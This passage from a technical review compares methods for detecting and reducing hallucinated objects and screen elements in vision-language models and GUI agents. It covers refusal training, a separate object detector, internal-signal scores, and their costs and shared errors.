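On VenusBench-GD, the trained models refused more absent targets and located more present ones, so they had not simply become more cautious. The paper doesn't report false refusals, but the 8-billion-parameter version falsely refused at most 30.3% of the benchmark's present targets.

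The improvement on OSWorld-G, from 51.3% to 57.4%, is harder to interpret. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model's overall score of 51.3% implies that it never refused when the target was absent. But as described earlier, the same model refused in 53.7% of such cases in another team's set-up. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving the model a clear way to refuse.

Answering over several rounds also seems to make it easier for a model to learn refusal without getting worse at ordinary clicks. Qwen3-VL-8B, trained by reinforcement learning to answer in one step, scored 55.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro without refusal examples in its training and 47.6% with them. The researchers attribute the drop to false refusals, since every ScreenSpot-Pro request has a target. *LookAgain* scored 60.2% even though its training included refusals, but unlike the one-step models, it was also trained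 on Gemini's demonstrations. A one-step model trained on Gemini's answers would be a fairer comparison.

### Asking a separate detector

A checker that shares no parts with the original model is less likely to repeat its mistakes. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector, to check the objects that a VLM mentions. The VLM needs no further training.

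Detector scores depend on wording, and a patch of background can receive a high score by chance. The method therefore searches for each object with four phrases. For a bowl, these are "bowl", "a photo of bowl", "an image containing bowl" and "bowl in the scene". If the bowl exists, all four searches should give good scores and mark the same place. The method combines these two kinds of evidence:

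S = √(A × B), where B = ρ × u × d

A is the average of the best scores from the four searches. B measures whether the searches agree on a location. To calculate it, the program takes the best box from each search and finds the largest group of overlapping boxes. The share of boxes in that group is ρ, and their average overlap (IoU) is u. The last factor, d, measures how clearly each best box beats the next-best candidate from the same search, with 0.5 for a tie.

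With invented numbers, three objects in the kitchen photograph might score as follows:

| Object | A | ρ | u | d | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Bowl (absent) | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Cup (two present) | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The detector recognises the cups as well as the table, but the cups score lower because two of the searches chose one cup and two chose the other. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that small and partly hidden objects also cause problems.

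In a description, the program deletes or neutralises any object that scores below a threshold. For a yes/no question, it shifts the model's preference between "yes" and "no" by an amount that depends on S, so a strong enough preference can still outweigh the detector's result.

On 500 COCO photographs, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object fell from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting the same number of objects from the descriptions at random lowered it to 43.4%, so about a third of the improvement could have come from mentioning fewer objects. The program covers only objects on a fixed vocabulary list, as does CHAIR, the measure used to calculate these percentages.

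The method also deletes true statements. When the researchers compared scoring formulas, each version removed 464 object mentions, the same number as the standard settings. Only 373 mentions were clearly hallucinated, so at least 91 of those removed were real or ambiguous.

Results on POPE show a similar trade-off. Averaged over three collections of photographs, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.1% on the adversarial questions but fell from 90.3% to 88.5% on the random ones. The model already made few errors on the random questions, so the detector had less to correct and more right answers it could turn into wrong ones.

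Giving the detector more influence makes this worse. On 3,000 adversarial questions, a moderate setting corrected 240 of the model's errors and introduced 109 new ones. At the strongest setting, the model recognised 72.1% of real objects, down from 84.9% at the moderate setting.

The check is fast, taking 0.37 seconds per photograph on one graphics card. This adds 16% to the 2.36 seconds LLaVA-1.5 needed to write its description. However, LLaVA-1.5 and the other two VLMs in the experiments are old, and the errors of newer models may be harder for a small detector to catch.

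For screens, the method would need a detector that recognises icons reliably. If the detector missed a faint back arrow, the agent would reject a real button. The detector may also share some of the model's biases, even though it is a separate program. If both had learned that a pale shape in the bottom-left corner is usually a back arrow, they could both report one that isn't there.

### Signals inside the model

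A detector can also look for signs of hallucination in the calculations the VLM has already made. *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vectors for the words of the request. In the models studied, these words come after the image, so their vectors can contain information from all parts of it.

Lai and colleagues read these vectors with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a vector from an earlier layer to show which words that vector makes most likely. When the image shows a ski slope and the request is "Please describe the image in detail", the vectors for the request's words make words such as "snow" and "ski" likely, although the request mentions neither. Lai and colleagues found that these vectors distinguish real from invented objects better than the vectors for the image patches do.

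Their score for an object word, such as "spoon", combines two parts:

score = 0.4 × (c × s) + 0.6 × (p × k)

- c is the highest probability that any word of the request gives to "spoon" under the logit lens.
- s is the similarity between the vector for "spoon" in the answer and the image patches that best match it.
- p is the average probability of "spoon" for the four request words that favour it most.
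- k measures how close the vector for "spoon" in the answer is to the average vector of those four words.

A low score suggests that the object is invented. In one example, a model reported a spoon that wasn't there. An older detector called GLSim missed the error because parts of the photograph looked like a spoon, but the new score flagged it.

On descriptions of COCO photographs, the AUROC was 86.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and 81.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. On Objects365, which has more categories, it was 76.3% and 77.4%. The method beat all the other detectors in both tests, although its lead is sometimes smaller than the text suggests. For Qwen3-VL on COCO, the paper reports a lead of 7.7 percentage points over GLSim, which it calls "the strongest baseline", but its table shows that a detector called SVAR did better than GLSim and trailed the method by only 5.7 points.

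An AUROC of 81% still allows many false alarms. Suppose the scores of real and invented objects follow bell curves of equal width, and a user sets the threshold to catch 75% of invented objects. The detector would then also flag about 28% of real objects. In these tests, about 11% of the objects that Qwen3-VL mentioned were invented. Among 1,000 mentioned objects, the detector would catch about 80 of the 107 invented ones and wrongly flag about 255 real ones, so only about one in four warnings would be right.

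The check added 0.56 seconds, or about 3%, to a 19.6-second answer from Qwen3-VL, and 0.10 seconds to a 1.87-second answer from LLaVA-1.5. It requires access to the model's internal vectors, which the providers of most commercial models don't offer. Its results also depend on which layer the vectors come from, especially in Qwen3-VL, and it can miss evidence stored under a synonym.

The score may be less reliable for agent requests such as "Click the back arrow", which, unlike "Please describe the image in detail", name the element whose existence is in doubt. The vectors for the click request could favour "arrow" because the request contains that word, whether or not the screen shows an arrow. Lai and colleagues did not test the score on such requests.

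#### When the position of a word does as well

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* compared seven detectors of this kind with a rule that rates an object as more likely to be invented the later it appears in a description. The rule uses neither the image nor the meaning of the words, but it works surprisingly well because invented objects tend to come late in long descriptions.

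On 5,000 COCO photographs, the rule averaged an AUROC of 80.5% across six models when it used position relative to text length, compared with 81.3% for SVAR, the best detector on average. The rule beat every detector on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, but SVAR was ahead on Qwen3-VL-8B, by 79.3% to 74.2%.

The researchers then tested whether the detectors rely on an object's position in the description. They took objects from the fifth sentence or later and removed the sentences before them, which moved each object closer to the start. A detector might then be less likely to flag the object because of its new position or because the earlier text was gone. To separate these effects, they also replaced the earlier sentences with text unrelated to the image, which kept the object's position nearly the same.

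For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 67% of the fall in suspicion for GLSim, 93% for SVAR, and 98% for a detector that measures attention to the preceding text. The study also describes a prompt that reduced the performance of position-dependent detectors to nearly chance level.

The study didn't test Instruction Lens Score, but the similarity s in that score comes from GLSim, so the score may have some of the same weakness. It is unclear from the published figures how much the score adds to position alone. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO, its AUROC is only 2.2 percentage points above that of the position rule (86.9% compared with 84.7%). For Qwen3-VL-8B, the difference is 6.8 points, but the two papers also report different results for GLSim on that model (73.3% and 64.7%). Testing the rule and the score on the same descriptions would show clearly how much the score adds.

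This weakness matters for agents because their reasoning traces are often short. If an agent mentions a nonexistent back arrow in its first sentence, a detector that has learned to flag words appearing late in the text will miss it.

Adding weaker detectors based only on output probabilities to a combination of stronger ones still improved the combination's area under the precision-recall curve by 7.6% in relative terms. Detectors that make different errors can therefore be worth combining even if some are poor on their own.

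### Costs and shared errors

The methods differ mainly in what they require and how much they slow the model down:

| Method | Requirements | Extra time per answer | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the screen first (Jin and colleagues) | training on 9,000 samples | longer answers, no timings | not reported |
| Second look (*LookAgain*) | about 70,000 demonstrations, then practice | up to six rounds, no timings | at most 30.3% false refusals on VenusBench-GD (8B) |
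| Separate detector (Ren and colleagues) | a second, small model | 16% | at least 91 of 464 deletions not clearly hallucinated |
| Internal signals (Lai and colleagues) | access to the model's vectors | 3% to 6% | depends on the threshold |

These results can't be used to rank the methods by their effect on existence hallucination, because the tests used different tasks, models and measures. Only the methods that require training have results on screens, and only *LookAgain* reports how often a model recognises that a requested element is missing. Its method is therefore the best-supported choice for recognising missing elements, though its advantage over a better prompt is uncertain.

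A program can delete a bowl that may not be in the image from a description and leave the rest intact, but an agent that rejects a click because the button may not exist has to search again or give up.

Whether a checker makes the same errors as the model matters as much as its average accuracy. If a model invents an element in 5% of its answers, a checker that misses 20% of those errors leaves an invented element in 1% of answers. A checker biased towards the same elements as the model might miss 70% of those errors, which leaves one in 3.5% of answers, even if it catches most other mistakes.

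Jin and colleagues' self-check is the most exposed to this problem, because the model checks a description it has just written. A detector based on internal signals uses information other than the written answer, but that information comes from the same calculations that produced the error. The second look adds new visual evidence, although the same model interprets it. A separate detector is the most independent of the four, but it makes errors of its own.

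A promising combination for screens is to have a different model examine the marked patch, which would add both new evidence and a second opinion. The software that turns tutorial videos into training data already does something similar when its first model has low confidence in a location. An agent could reserve this check for actions that are hard to undo, so ordinary clicks would take no longer.
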